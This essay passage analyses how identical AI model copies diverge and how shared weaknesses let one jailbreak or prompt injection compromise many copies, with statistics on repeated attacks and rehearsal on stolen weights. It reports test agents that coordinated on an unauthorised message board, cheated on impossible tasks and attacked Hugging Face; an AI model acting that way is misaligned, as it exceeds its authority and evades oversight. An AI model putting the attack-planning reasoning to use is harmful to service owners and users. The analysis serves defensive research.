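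Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested whether rounding changes what a model refuses to do, using three small chat models and 400 jailbreaks (prompts written to get a model to do something it would otherwise refuse). The original version of Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45% of the jailbreaks, and the 4-bit version with about 35%. Rounding Qwen2.5-3B to 4 bits made no significant difference on the jailbreaks, but it raised the rate of harmful answers from 18% to 24% in another test, in which Kaya wrote the first few words of a compliant answer and let the model continue. The third model showed no significant change in either test.

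For Llama, 180 jailbreaks worked on the original, and 126 of those (70%) also worked on the 4-bit version. The other 54 worked only on the original, and 13 more worked only on the 4-bit version. The models always chose the most likely next word, so resending a failed jailbreak unchanged would not have helped. A second AI model judged the answers, and it did not always agree with human judges, so some of the 67 mismatches may be labelling errors. Even so, an attacker could not have relied on a jailbreak perfected on one version to work on the other.

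Gentler rounding can also change which prompts get harmful answers. In the test with ready-made openings, the 8-bit versions gave harmful answers about as often as the originals, but the verdict changed for 3% to 10% of the prompts, sometimes from harmless to harmful and sometimes the reverse.

Kaya then tested whether any disturbance of the same size would have the same effect as 4-bit rounding. When Kaya shuffled the rounding errors among the weights, or replaced them with random ones, the average change in compliance was close to zero. Applying half of each real error produced a little over half of Llama's change. A popular 4-bit format from a different program barely changed either model's compliance rate. The effect therefore depends on exactly how the program rounds. Two people who use the same program and settings should get identical files with identical weaknesses, while someone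 using another program may get different ones.

Rounding can also make a model's answers less varied. *Quantization Amplifies Determinism, Not Bias* (2026) compared versions of three models on questions with several good answers. In the smallest model, 4-bit rounding raised the chance that two answers would recommend the same brand by 5.1 percentage points. A reduced-precision version may thus differ from the original in a lasting way, while the temporary differences among its own instances are smaller.

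These versions often share a name. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) notes that companies offering a freely available model may quantise it, train it further or modify it in other ways. *DiFR* (2025) put the same 2,000 prompts to five public services offering Llama 3.1 8B and compared their answers with those of a 16-bit copy. Some services diverged from the copy much more than others, though this does not show which had altered the weights, because other settings can also change the answers. An attacker therefore cannot assume that two services advertising the same model are running the same thing. The customers of any one service may still all be using copies of a single file.

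## What still differs when identical copies run

Two people can send the same question to identical copies of an AI model at the same moment and get different answers, even when the chips are working correctly. Most services choose each word partly at random. Chips also round their results in slightly different ways, and each instance may have different earlier text or stored memory to draw on.

### Choosing the next word

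A language model doesn't produce a word directly. It calculates a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, according to how well that token would continue the text so far. The program that runs the model turns the scores into probabilities, picks one token, adds it to the text and starts again. If token i has the score z_i, the usual formula for its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

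where exp is the exponential function, the sum covers every token in the vocabulary, and T is a setting called the temperature.

Suppose somebody asks a model how to open a lock, and only three words have a realistic chance of starting the reply: "Sorry" with a score of 2, "First" with 1 and "Why" with 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. At 0.5, "Sorry" rises to 87% and "First" falls to 12%. The formula doesn't work at 0, so a program set to "temperature 0" takes the token with the highest score.

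One early choice can affect the whole answer, because the model continues from its own words. An answer that opens with "First" will probably go on to explain how to open the lock. Two instances are also more likely to diverge in a longer answer. If they had a 99% chance of picking the same token each time, they would match throughout a 300-token answer only about 5% of the time.

The random choices come from a seed, a starting number like the one used in training. LMSYS, the organisation behind the serving program SGLang, explains in *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* how to give each request its own seed. The program uses the seed to calculate a random-looking number for each token, adds it to the token's score and picks the token with the highest total. The same input and seed then give the same answer, even above temperature 0.

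Services normally draw new random numbers for each request, so the differences sampling causes between instances are transient. If an owner instead gave each instance its own fixed seed, each instance would always give the same reply to exactly the same message. Differences between instances would then persist, at least for that message.

### How other people's requests change a sum

Even at temperature 0, identical instances often give different answers to the same text, because computers keep only a limited number of digits.

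Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. The AI researcher Horace He gives a more extreme example in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. He took eight numbers whose exact total is zero, added them in 10,000 random orders using ordinary computer arithmetic, and got 102 different totals.

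Horace He repeated one large multiplication 1,000 times on the same graphics processor and got the same bits every time. He thinks the common explanation for the varying answers, that the processor's many parallel cores finish in an unpredictable order, is mostly wrong.

His own explanation is that a server processes several people's requests together, in a batch. If the batch is large, each core can do whole sums alone. If the batch is small, some cores would be idle, so the program may split each long sum among several cores and add up their subtotals, which changes the order of the additions. The number of other people using the server can therefore alter the last digits of a model's scores, although the content of their messages makes no difference.

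Such a small change usually doesn't affect the text. But if the top two tokens are almost tied, it can reverse their order, and the rest of the answer continues from a different word.

Thinking Machines Lab gave a large model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to and including the word "in" after Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Later near ties between possible next tokens must have produced most of the other versions.

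The company then replaced the parts of the program that add numbers with versions that use the same order for any batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. The new code was slower. With a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 55 seconds instead of 26, though improving one part cut this to 42. LMSYS later reduced the average slowdown to about 34% in its own tests. In 50 trials with varying batches, one of its prompts produced 18 different answers in normal mode and only one in the new mode. Because of the slowdown, LMSYS recommends the new mode mainly for debugging and for work that has to be reproducible, so many everyday services probably still have this variation.

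Server load also has an effect above temperature 0. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured how much a token's probability changed when the model processed the same prompt alongside different ones. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 changed most, and those near 0 or 1 changed much less. A model that is almost certain to refuse a request should therefore remain so however busy the server is. Load may slightly change the odds for a borderline request, but the random choice of words already makes its outcome unpredictable.

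### Different chips and number formats

Chips of different designs can also add numbers in different orders. Zhu, Thai and colleagues (2026) write in *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference* that data centres often contain several generations of chips from more than one maker.

Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran three models at temperature 0 on three Nvidia chip designs. At least two of the designs produced different texts for between 31% and 100% of the problems, depending on the model and problem set. When the researchers used a single design and varied only the mix of requests in a batch, up to 25% of the texts differed.

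These rates seem high for such small rounding errors, since models are usually sure of the next token. At a typical position, the top token was at least 50 times as likely as the runner-up. At about 1% of positions, though, it was no more than about 10% likelier. If p is the chance that a change of chip alters any one token, the chance that it alters an answer of L tokens somewhere is

1 − (1 − p)^L.

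Cooper and colleagues found that changing the chip typically moved the gap between the top two scores by about 0.063. For small values of x, the share of positions with a gap below x was roughly 0.1 times x. Only a shift in the runner-up's favour can change the choice, which halves the chance, so

p ≈ ½ × 0.1 × 0.063 ≈ 0.003.

For a 500-token answer, this gives 1 − 0.997⁵⁰⁰, or about 78%. The estimate is rough, since the researchers' fuller calculation typically predicted about one and a half times as much divergence as they measured.

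They then rewrote the code for the model's linear layers, the large multiplications that make up most of its arithmetic. In the new code, the order of the additions depends only on the size of the calculation, so every chip follows the same steps. Seven test calculations gave identical bits on all three chip designs. In full answers, the differences between chips disappeared in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and problem set. In the twelfth, the text still differed for one problem, because two tokens were exactly tied on one of the chips. The researchers traced this to the attention step, which combines information from different parts of the text. Their code does not cover that step. The final answer was the same on all three chips.

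Zhu and colleagues argue that most users don't need identical bits. Chips usually add in 32 bits and round the result to 16 bits before the next step. Most of the error comes from that rounding, and the error grows through the model's layers. Small errors did not change the model's answers to medical exam questions, but errors above a certain size were much more likely to do so. The researchers' method keeps the errors small but takes 70% to 120% more time per token, whereas doing everything in 32 bits makes the model 4.2 to 13.1 times slower.

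Cooper and colleagues found no such safe level. Reducing the rounding error tenfold made changed tokens about ten times rarer but never eliminated them. The two findings are compatible because Cooper and colleagues counted changed tokens, while Zhu and colleagues counted changed answers. Changed answers matter more for exploits, since it makes little difference whether an assistant refuses a scammer's request to transfer money with "I can't" or "I'm unable to".

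Even two 16-bit formats, FP16 and BF16, can produce different texts. FP16 keeps more digits of each number, while BF16 covers a wider range of sizes. The same master file may run in either format, depending on a server's settings. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, compared the two on the same hardware and found that 49% to 100% of prompts produced different texts, depending on the model and the task.

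How much this affected the results depended on the task. When the model Qwen2.5-3B wrote short programs in both formats, only 26% of the pairs were identical token for token, but 97.6% gave the same result when tested. On 19% of maths problems, however, the choice of format changed whether the model's final answer was right. An exploit might therefore occasionally work in one format and fail in the other, but this would probably happen much less often than a change in wording.

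A server's chip design and number format can stay the same for months, while its load changes. Any differences they cause persist for an instance that stays on that server, but a service may send the next request to a different server. The same applies to errors from the rare faulty chips that miscalculate.

### Context and memory

In the tests by Cooper and colleagues, one apparent hardware effect came from the date in the prompt. One model's standard prompt includes the current date, so when a set of tests ran past midnight, some chips received a different date from others. This alone made the texts differ between chips for up to 37.6% of problems that would otherwise have matched perfectly. The researchers therefore fixed the date in all the results they reported.

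The date was part of the model's context, which is all the text the model processes when it generates a token. Context can also include the owner's standing instructions, documents, the conversation so far and notes from earlier conversations. A difference in context gives two instances different inputs, whereas rounding makes their calculations differ slightly even when the input is the same.

Differences in saved notes can affect whether an exploit works. If one assistant has a note that its owner's bank never asks for passwords by email, it may recognise a fake bank email that deceives an identical copy without the note. The note will still be available when the attacker tries again.

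Copies can also diverge without anyone planning it. In *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality through Social Interactions in LLM-Based Communities* (2024), Takata, Masumori and Ikegami placed ten agents on a simulated 50-by-50 grid. All ten used the same model, Llama 2, and started with no personality or memories. They could move and exchange messages with agents up to five squares away, and each kept its own running memory. According to a summary in *Self-Emergence Agent Architecture* (2026), the agents came to differ in behaviour, emotion and personality. They shared one set of weights, so the lasting differences had to be in their memories, their positions and the messages they received, and resetting all of these would have made the agents identical again.

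*Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) describes a more direct test of memory. Fifty agents, each with a persona (a description of the character to play), interacted freely without an assigned goal and built up memories. The researchers swapped memories between an agent with an authoritarian persona and other agents, leaving everyone's persona unchanged. Across 20 swaps, the new memories were enough to change how the agents behaved in tests. The researchers also swapped two agents' memories and conversations and then restarted the simulation. Each agent's later behaviour followed the memories and conversations it had received.

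Personas and the choice of model also affected behaviour, and the test could not fully separate the effects of memory from those of persona. An authoritarian agent writes its memories in its own way, so transplanting them carries over some of its character as well as its experiences.

In all ten runs of the simulation, the agents mixed widely at first and then settled into a small number of lasting pairs. An agent that talks mostly to one partner reads different things than the rest of the group does, which may make the copies differ more.

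A short description probably makes copies differ less than a long history does. *Mitigating Identity Essentialism in LLM Agents with Longitudinal Life Trajectories* (2026) reports that when researchers give agents fixed profiles, agents from the same social group vary too little and agents from different groups differ too much. If an owner tells a thousand copies that they are nurses, the copies may still be very similar to each other.

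The same paper proposes giving each agent a detailed record of events in its life and an adapter, a small set of extra weights that belongs to that agent alone. Training updates the adapter throughout the agent's life to store its experience. Two former copies with different adapters no longer match bit for bit, and clearing their contexts would not change that. The owner can also copy an adapter to new instances, much as an aspen root passes a mutation on to its suckers.

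### Which differences last, and who can see them

Differences between instances also vary in how easily the owner can remove them and how easily an attacker can detect them.

| Source | How long it lasts | Can the owner remove it? | Can an attacker see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of tokens | Transient, unless each instance keeps its own seed | Yes, with temperature 0 or one shared seed | Yes, by repeating a message |
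| Server load | Transient | Yes, with slower code | Perhaps, from small changes in the replies |
| Chip design | Persistent on one server, but a retry may reach another | Yes, by using one design; largely, with slower code | Perhaps, from small changes in the replies |
| Number format | Persistent on one server, but a retry may reach another | Yes, by using one format everywhere | Perhaps, by comparing replies with those of a known copy |
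| Standing instructions | Persistent | Yes, by giving every instance the same ones | Partly, if the replies reveal them |
| Conversation so far | Persistent until the conversation ends | Yes, by starting a new one | Largely, if the attacker took part in it |
| Long-term memory | Persistent | Yes, by erasing it | Partly, if the replies reveal it |
| Later training | Persistent | Yes, by reloading the original weights | Only through its effects on behaviour |

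The owner can, at least in principle, remove every difference in the table, which nobody can do for the stems of an aspen or a tank of Amazon mollies. Owners may also want to remove some differences for reasons unrelated to attackers. As Cooper and colleagues point out, banks, hospitals and law firms may need to reproduce a model's exact answer for an audit. They would lose little protection by removing the randomness if an attacker could have got around it by trying again.

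An assistant becomes less useful when its long-term memory is erased, because it forgets its owner's habits and past decisions. Differences in memory between copies may therefore survive in ordinary use, even if nobody values them for security.

An attacker who can see how instances differ can more easily adapt an exploit to each one. Fu and colleagues suggest that someone might infer a provider's hardware, batch size or load from small variations in its model's output. These details would reveal little about what would fool the model. An instance's memory is much more useful to an attacker, who can mention a colleague's name or a recent purchase to seem genuine. The attacker can also add to the instance's context by sending it messages.

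### Robin Hanson's short-lived copies

How much copies diverge depends partly on how long they run. *The Age of Em* (2016), by the economist Robin Hanson, uses standard economics and other sciences to predict what a society of brain emulations, or "ems", would be like. In Hanson's account, a new copy starts with exactly the same memories and mental habits as the original, then has its own experiences.

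Most ems never diverge far from the state in which they were copied. An em can make temporary copies, called spurs, at the start of a working day, and these end or retire when the day is over. Many work for only an hour of subjective time. Spurs do most of the work in this economy because they are two or three times cheaper, although they give up the chance to learn from their tasks.

Hanson expects most ems to have lived for at least 50 subjective years, the age at which they would be most productive. A spur that works for an hour after 50 years of shared life has been separate from the other spurs for only about 1/440,000 of its life. If a habit formed in those 50 years makes one spur easy to deceive, the others are likely to be just as easy to deceive.

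Today, the closest thing to a spur is an instance that answers one request and then ends. Like a spur, it starts with a fully formed mind and has almost no time to diverge from other instances, though its instructions and request may distinguish it from them.

Copies that last longer have more chance to diverge. Hanson expects newly copied teams to develop distinct cultures quickly. In a passage the economist Bryan Caplan quotes on Econlib, Hanson predicts that groups of ems copied from the same person may discourage open disagreement. They would emphasise their shared mental style and early memories, because their recent opinions and memories often differ.

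Employers might try to limit this variety among workers. Hanson predicts that ems will want productivity to vary a lot among trainees but little among workers. That makes sense if employers can pick the best trainee and copy it, much as a company could train twenty models and release only the most cautious.

Caplan doubts much of Hanson's forecast. He expects ems to be more like robots, with little personality or disagreement. If so, even long-lived copies might stay very similar. He also objects to Hanson's suggestion that well-designed computers can protect ems from disease, and asks why computer viruses couldn't harm them as germs harm us.

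### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

Instances can behave very differently after days of separate work. In July 2026, for example, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

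The 500 agents ran two different models. About 95% were instances of an unreleased research model and about 5% were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, so it would be wrong to conclude that 500 copies of the same mind chose not to take part.

Most of the 500 do not seem to have refused, either. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. More than 90% of them quickly joined, although some may have taken part only briefly. This means that at most 53 of the agents that stayed out came from this group. Many of the others may have stopped running too early, or arrived too late, to have the same chance to join.

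The agents could read each other's messages, so the 90% figure does not measure how similar they were on their own. METR found that they were generally inclined to help their peers. An agent that would have ignored an opportunity on its own might have joined in after seeing hundreds of others do so.

The agents on the board were an unrepresentative sample of instances. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, using several models, and the ones that looked for ways to cheat had usually received a task that was impossible to complete as intended. Two instances with the same weights could therefore behave very differently when only one of them had a task it could solve.

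Once on the board, the agents divided up the work. Some coordinated large groups, while others specialised in one part of a project. One agent promised to run an experiment that would probably ruin its own task, then tried to postpone it for two hours. Another agent pressed it to keep its promise, and the first agent appears to have given in.

The agents also showed signs of thinking alike. Two of them seem to have independently invented personal mailboxes on the board, about five hours apart. Agents often understood messages that seemed too brief for an outsider to understand. METR suggests this may be because they were instances of the same or similar models on the same or similar tasks.

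The agents had different tasks, amounts of time left and messages to respond to. Among those already established on the board, these differences seem to have influenced what each agent did in the attack more than whether it joined.

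## How differences between copies limit what one exploit can do

Suppose an owner runs a million copies of a digital mind, and an attempted exploit works on 1% of them on average. Every exploit might fool about 10,000 copies, or 99 out of every 100 exploits might fool none while the remaining one fools them all. The average is the same in both cases, so to judge how bad a single attack could be, the owner also needs to know how often the copies fail together.

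### The average and the spread

Suppose an attacker picks one exploit at random from all those available and uses it against a population of N members. Let X_i be 1 if the exploit works on member i and 0 if it doesn't. If the exploit has probability p of working on each member, each X_i has variance p(1 − p).

The correlation between two members' results, ρ, is 0 if one result gives no information about the other and 1 if the two always match. If ρ is the same for every pair, the covariance of each pair, which measures how much the two results vary together, is ρp(1 − p).

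The compromised fraction of the population is

F = (X_1 + X_2 + … + X_N) / N

To find its variance, add up the N variances and the N(N − 1) covariances (each pair counts twice), then divide by N²:

Var(F) = [N p(1 − p) + N(N − 1) ρ p(1 − p)] / N²

= p(1 − p)[ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]

As N grows, the term (1 − ρ)/N shrinks towards zero, but ρ doesn't change. Starting more copies therefore averages out chance differences between them but doesn't reduce the weaknesses they share.

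The table below shows the formula's results for a million copies and a p of 1%. The middle column describes a population started from 100 different templates, with 10,000 copies of each and no weaknesses shared between templates. In that column, ρ is an average over all pairs.

| | Fully correlated (ρ = 1) | 100 unrelated templates (ρ ≈ 0.01) | Independent (ρ = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number compromised | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
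| Standard deviation | 99,500 | 9,950 | 100 |
| Chance that one exploit compromises every copy | 1% | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| Chance that an exploit that works on one copy works on another | 100% | 2% | 1% |

With full correlation, the owner has a 99% chance of losing nothing and a 1% chance of losing every copy. With independence, about 95% of attacks compromise between 9,800 and 10,200 copies. Even a correlation of 0.01 makes the standard deviation a hundred times larger than it is under independence. In a very large population with correlation ρ, the share of copies compromised varies about as much as it would among 1/ρ independent copies, which here is a hundred rather than a million.

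The bottom row comes from the formula p + ρ(1 − p), and a population is uniformly exploitable if the result is close to 100%. That can happen because ρ is close to 1, as in the first column, or because p is. The Cavendish plantlets in the Taiwanese trial field were uniformly exploitable mainly because p was close to 1, since nearly all of them were susceptible to the fungus.

If every compromised copy does its owner the same amount of harm, the expected harm is identical in all three columns. Often, though, the harm per copy depends on how many are compromised together. A hospital that loses 1% of its AI assistants can give their work to the others, but if it loses all of them at once, there are none left to take over the work.

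### Class breaks

People who work in computer security call the fully correlated case a class break. *Class Breaks*, by the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2016), defines it as a vulnerability that breaks an entire class of systems instead of just one. Schneier uses door locks as an example. Picking a mechanical lock takes skill and time, and success with one doesn't guarantee success with another of the same design. But an attacker who finds a design flaw in a hotel's electronic locks may be able to make a key card that opens every door. If the attacker publishes the software for making the card, people with no skill can use it.

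Schneier compares the two kinds of lock to two kinds of insurance. Burglaries and house fires affect a few homes in a neighbourhood each year, whereas a flood or an earthquake affects everyone there or no one. Insurers can cover both but have to plan for them differently.

Schneier points out that the comparison with floods is limited because attackers, unlike floods, adapt to defences. They study a system to find its class breaks, then use them until somebody fixes them. The 1% in the first column of the table is the risk from an exploit chosen at random, and an attacker who can search for a better exploit raises that risk.

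### What searching adds

Suppose that the attacker has 300 candidate exploits, each with an independent 1% chance of working on a population of identical copies. The chance that at least one of them compromises every copy is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

In a population of a million independent members, each candidate compromises about 10,000, give or take 100 or 200. The best of the 300 would typically compromise about 10,300, or 1.03% of the population. If the population instead consisted of copies of 100 unrelated templates, the best candidate would usually work on four or five templates and so compromise 40,000 or 50,000 copies.

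An attacker willing to use all 300 exploits on every independent member would still compromise about 950,000 of them, since each has a 95% chance of falling to at least one. But independence makes the attack take much more work. With identical copies, the attacker needs about 100 tries on average to find an exploit that works, and can then use it a million times without a failure. Compromising every independent member takes about 100 tries for each one, or 100 million in all, and around 99 million of those would fail, giving the owner many chances to notice.

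If many of an attacker's 300 candidates are versions of the same idea, they may be less likely to include one that works than 300 independent candidates would be. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested attacks that revise a jailbreak step by step. Most of the successes came in the first few steps, and later steps added fewer and fewer. An attacker who revises one poor idea 300 times may therefore have much less than a 95% chance of success.

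### Repeating the same exploit

An attacker can also keep using one exploit on the same target. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability q, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − q)^K.

If each attempt has a probability q of 10% of succeeding, at least one of fifty attempts will succeed 99.5% of the time. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that even with a q of 1%, at least one of 90 attempts will succeed about 60% of the time. They warn that the formula may not hold if some requests are harder than others or if the attacker adapts.

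The formula applies only to transient differences. If 10% of the members are always vulnerable to an exploit and the other 90% never are, the first attempt compromises that 10% and the next 49 compromise no others.

Nguyen and colleagues sent each of 50 harmful requests 100 times to Llama 2, a small language model from Meta. They used no jailbreak and a common setting for random word choice. An AI judge found at least one harmful answer to half of the requests. In the researchers' main benchmark, the same judge had found none when the model received the requests without a jailbreak. A cruder test, which only checked that an answer lacked the usual phrases of refusal, counted all 50 requests as successes, although some of the answers were incoherent or irrelevant. The measured value of q therefore depends heavily on how the answers are judged, but one refusal is weak evidence that the next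 copy will refuse too.

Transient differences can also make identical copies look much more varied than they are. Suppose that one exploit in ten has a 10% chance of working on each attempt, against any copy, and that the other nine never work. The average success rate p is 1%. If the attacker tries a random exploit once on each copy, the correlation between two copies is

ρ = Var(q) / [p(1 − p)] = 0.0009 / 0.0099 ≈ 0.09

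where Var(q) is the variance of the success rate from one exploit to another. The correlation is low because even the exploit that works, after fooling one copy, has only a 10% chance of fooling the next. If the attacker instead tries the chosen exploit fifty times on every copy, it compromises either 99.5% of them or none. The correlation between the copies' final results rises to 0.99. To find out whether copies share a weakness, researchers should therefore attack each of them many times.

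Published tests of prompt injection fall between the two extremes. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. VentureBeat gives rates for Claude Opus 4.6, a February 2026 model, operating a computer through the graphical interface without extra safeguards. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes figures for newer models. The last column below shows the formula's prediction based on the success rate for one attempt.

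| Model | One attempt | Several attempts | Prediction if attempts were independent | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% in 10 | 38% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% in 100 | 99% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 78.6% in 200 | Nearly 100% | VentureBeat |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% in 15 | 38% | Schneier |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% in 15 | 3% | Schneier |

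Repetition helped the attackers in every case, but less than the formula predicts. The most likely reason is that some cases were much harder than others. Attackers tend to succeed early on the easy ones, so later attempts are mostly on the hard ones.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, built a statistical model of repeated jailbreaking in which each harmful request has a fixed difficulty, plus a random amount that changes with each attempt. In one Qwen chat model, a request one standard deviation easier than a typical one succeeded about six times as often per attempt, compared with less than twice as often in a smaller Qwen model. The more widely requests vary in difficulty, the more slowly the last few succeed. Using data from up to 100 altered versions of each request, Biroli could predict the success rate after 10,000 versions.

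These tests attacked one template at a time, so the lasting differences were between requests or situations, not between individual copies. Copies in ordinary use are also in different situations, and some of those differences last. VentureBeat reports that prompt injections against Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. If an owner had some instances writing code there and others clicking through web pages, the two groups would have the same weights but very different chances of being fooled, and repeating the attack would do little to reduce that difference.

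### Rehearsal on a private copy

Repeated attempts on a target risk alerting its owner. An attacker who holds the mind template can avoid this by starting a private copy and attacking that first. If an exploit fails, the attacker deletes the copy, starts another from the same file, which has no memory of the earlier attempt, and tries something else. A confidence trickster, by contrast, can practise only on other people or on the intended victim, who may remember the last attempt.

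Rehearsing in private lets an attacker learn whether an exploit works before using it. An untested exploit with a 1% chance of working will probably fail against a million identical copies, and others will be able to see the failure. An attacker who first tries 300 such exploits in private has a 95% chance of finding one that works. If the copies choose their words at random, rehearsal shows how often an exploit works instead of giving a definite result. A thousand private runs would measure a 10% success rate to within about two percentage points, which is enough to plan how many attempts the real attack will need.

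Plant pathologists can do something similar by infecting cuttings in a greenhouse before the disease reaches a plantation. But each trial takes weeks or months, nobody can return an infected plant to its earlier state, and the next cutting is a slightly different plant.

Philosophers have discussed these powers over brain emulations mainly as a threat to the emulations' welfare. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, quotes Anders Sandberg's warning that anyone with access to the computer running an emulation could change, erase or copy it without detection. Chomanski also quotes the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza, who imagine the operator of a simulated world going back to a save point. An attacker with a stolen emulation could similarly question it, reset it and try again until some approach worked, then use that approach on copies the attacker does not hold.

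How well a rehearsal predicts the real attack depends on what the attacker has copied. A template doesn't include the target's later memories or its owner's instructions, so a story that fools the private copy may contradict something the target has since learned. Stealing the target's memory as well as its template would remove that obstacle, at least until the target learned something new.

Protection can also come from outside what is copied. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that the two models have identical weights. Fable 5.1, which is for general use, has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5.1, which is for approved users, has looser ones. A request that works on Mythos 5.1 may therefore fail on Fable 5.1, and someone who tested an exploit on the weights alone would not discover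 this.

Any customer of an AI service can test exploits on the same model that other customers use, but the company can watch for this and close the account. An attacker who has the model's file can test exploits without that risk. In *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), Xander Davies of the UK's AI Security Institute estimates that models with downloadable weights are about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Private testing probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because people who download a model can also run it without its developer's external safeguards or retrain it to stop refusing requests.

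The risk to brain emulations depends largely on whether attackers can obtain a template or the computers to run it. Eckersley and Sandberg expect emulation to be comparatively safe if owners can effectively enforce their property rights in computing time, and more likely to destabilise international politics if that time is easy to steal. Stolen computing time would also let an attacker run more rehearsals. They tentatively support open research and open-source software, which needn't increase the risk, because developers can publish the program that runs emulations without publishing anyone's saved mind. But attackers could then study the program, and a flaw in it might affect emulations of entirely different people.

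### Could one very secure template be enough?

Making copies identical does not raise p, because a template is equally hard to fool however many copies its owner runs. An owner with only one template can also spend the whole security budget on it. If that reduced p from 1% to 0.01%, an attacker with 300 candidate exploits would have only a 3% chance of finding one that worked, and a random exploit would compromise an average of 100 copies out of a million. Most owners would prefer this to a varied population with a p of 10%, where every exploit would compromise about 100,000 copies out of a million.

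There is good evidence that developers can make templates much harder to exploit. On the Gray Swan benchmark, the chance of a successful attack within 15 attempts was 2.0% for Claude Opus 5, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8, and Schneier notes that it was 16.5% for the best model from another company. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 test scenarios where the model used a web browser. But 129 scenarios are too few to establish a p as low as 0.01%. Even if attacks could succeed in 2% of such scenarios, a random set of 129 would contain no successes about 7% of the time.

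By the end of 2025, the AI Security Institute (AISI) had found universal jailbreaks, which work for many kinds of harmful request, in every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. They were getting harder to find for some models and kinds of request. AISI needed 40 times as much expert effort for one model as for another released six months earlier. Davies describes an improvement of about this size as a rise from ten minutes to seven hours, which is still less than a working day. In AISI's tests, a model's general ability was a poor predictor of how well it resisted jailbreaks, so a more intelligent template isn't necessarily safer.

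A template can also be more secure against one kind of exploit than another. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was its most robust model so far on an external test of prompt injection. But it was somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify, and it gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. An attacker who can choose between these approaches will choose the one that works best, so the p that matters is the one for the kind of exploit the template resists least. Schneier thinks prompt injection is impossible to prevent in general, but he accepts that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases.

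Even a real reduction in p mainly makes the attacker's search longer. If p falls from 1% to 0.01%, an attacker needs about 30,000 independent candidates, instead of 300, for a 95% chance of finding one that works on every copy. That might deter someone who has to invent each candidate by hand and try it on a monitored service, but it would be less of an obstacle to someone with a private copy and a program that generates and tests candidates automatically.

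The case for a single secure template is therefore strong if the owner wants to keep average losses low, but the rare exploit that works on one copy will still work on nearly all of them. Unlike a banana grower, the owner can correct the template and restart every copy from the new version. If the attacker tries a new exploit on a few copies first, the owner may notice and correct the flaw before the rest are affected. But an attacker who has already rehearsed the exploit can skip this trial and send it to all million copies in the same minute.

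## Evidence from identical programs and related AI models

A software company has already accidentally sent one harmful file to millions of copies of the same program. Researchers have also tested how often AI models fail on the same inputs, using models that range from copies of one file to rival companies' products. The results give some idea of how alike the members of a population must be before one input can harm most of them.

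### One file and 8.5 million crashed computers

Falcon, a program made by the security company CrowdStrike, watches computers for signs of attack. Several times a day, CrowdStrike sends it small files that describe new signs to look for. On 19 July 2024, one of these files made Windows crash. Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that it affected 8.5 million computers. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of the affected computers belonged to organisations that run critical services. Airlines cancelled more than 5,000 flights that day.

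CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a check introduced in version 7.11 of Falcon in February 2024. The check had 21 fields, but the program supplied values for only 20. This did no harm at first because every file that used the check accepted any value in the 21st field, so Falcon never tried to read the missing one. The file of 19 July required a particular value there, so Falcon tried to read the 21st entry in a list of 20 and read from an invalid place in memory. Because part of Falcon runs in the core of the operating system, Windows crashed too.

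Every copy of version 7.11 had contained this flaw for almost five months. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company had stress-tested the check and then used it successfully in four earlier updates. Neither the tests nor the updates exposed the flaw, because both accepted anything in the last field. A long run of successes on identical copies is therefore weak evidence that they have no shared flaw, because each successful use may have followed the same safe path.

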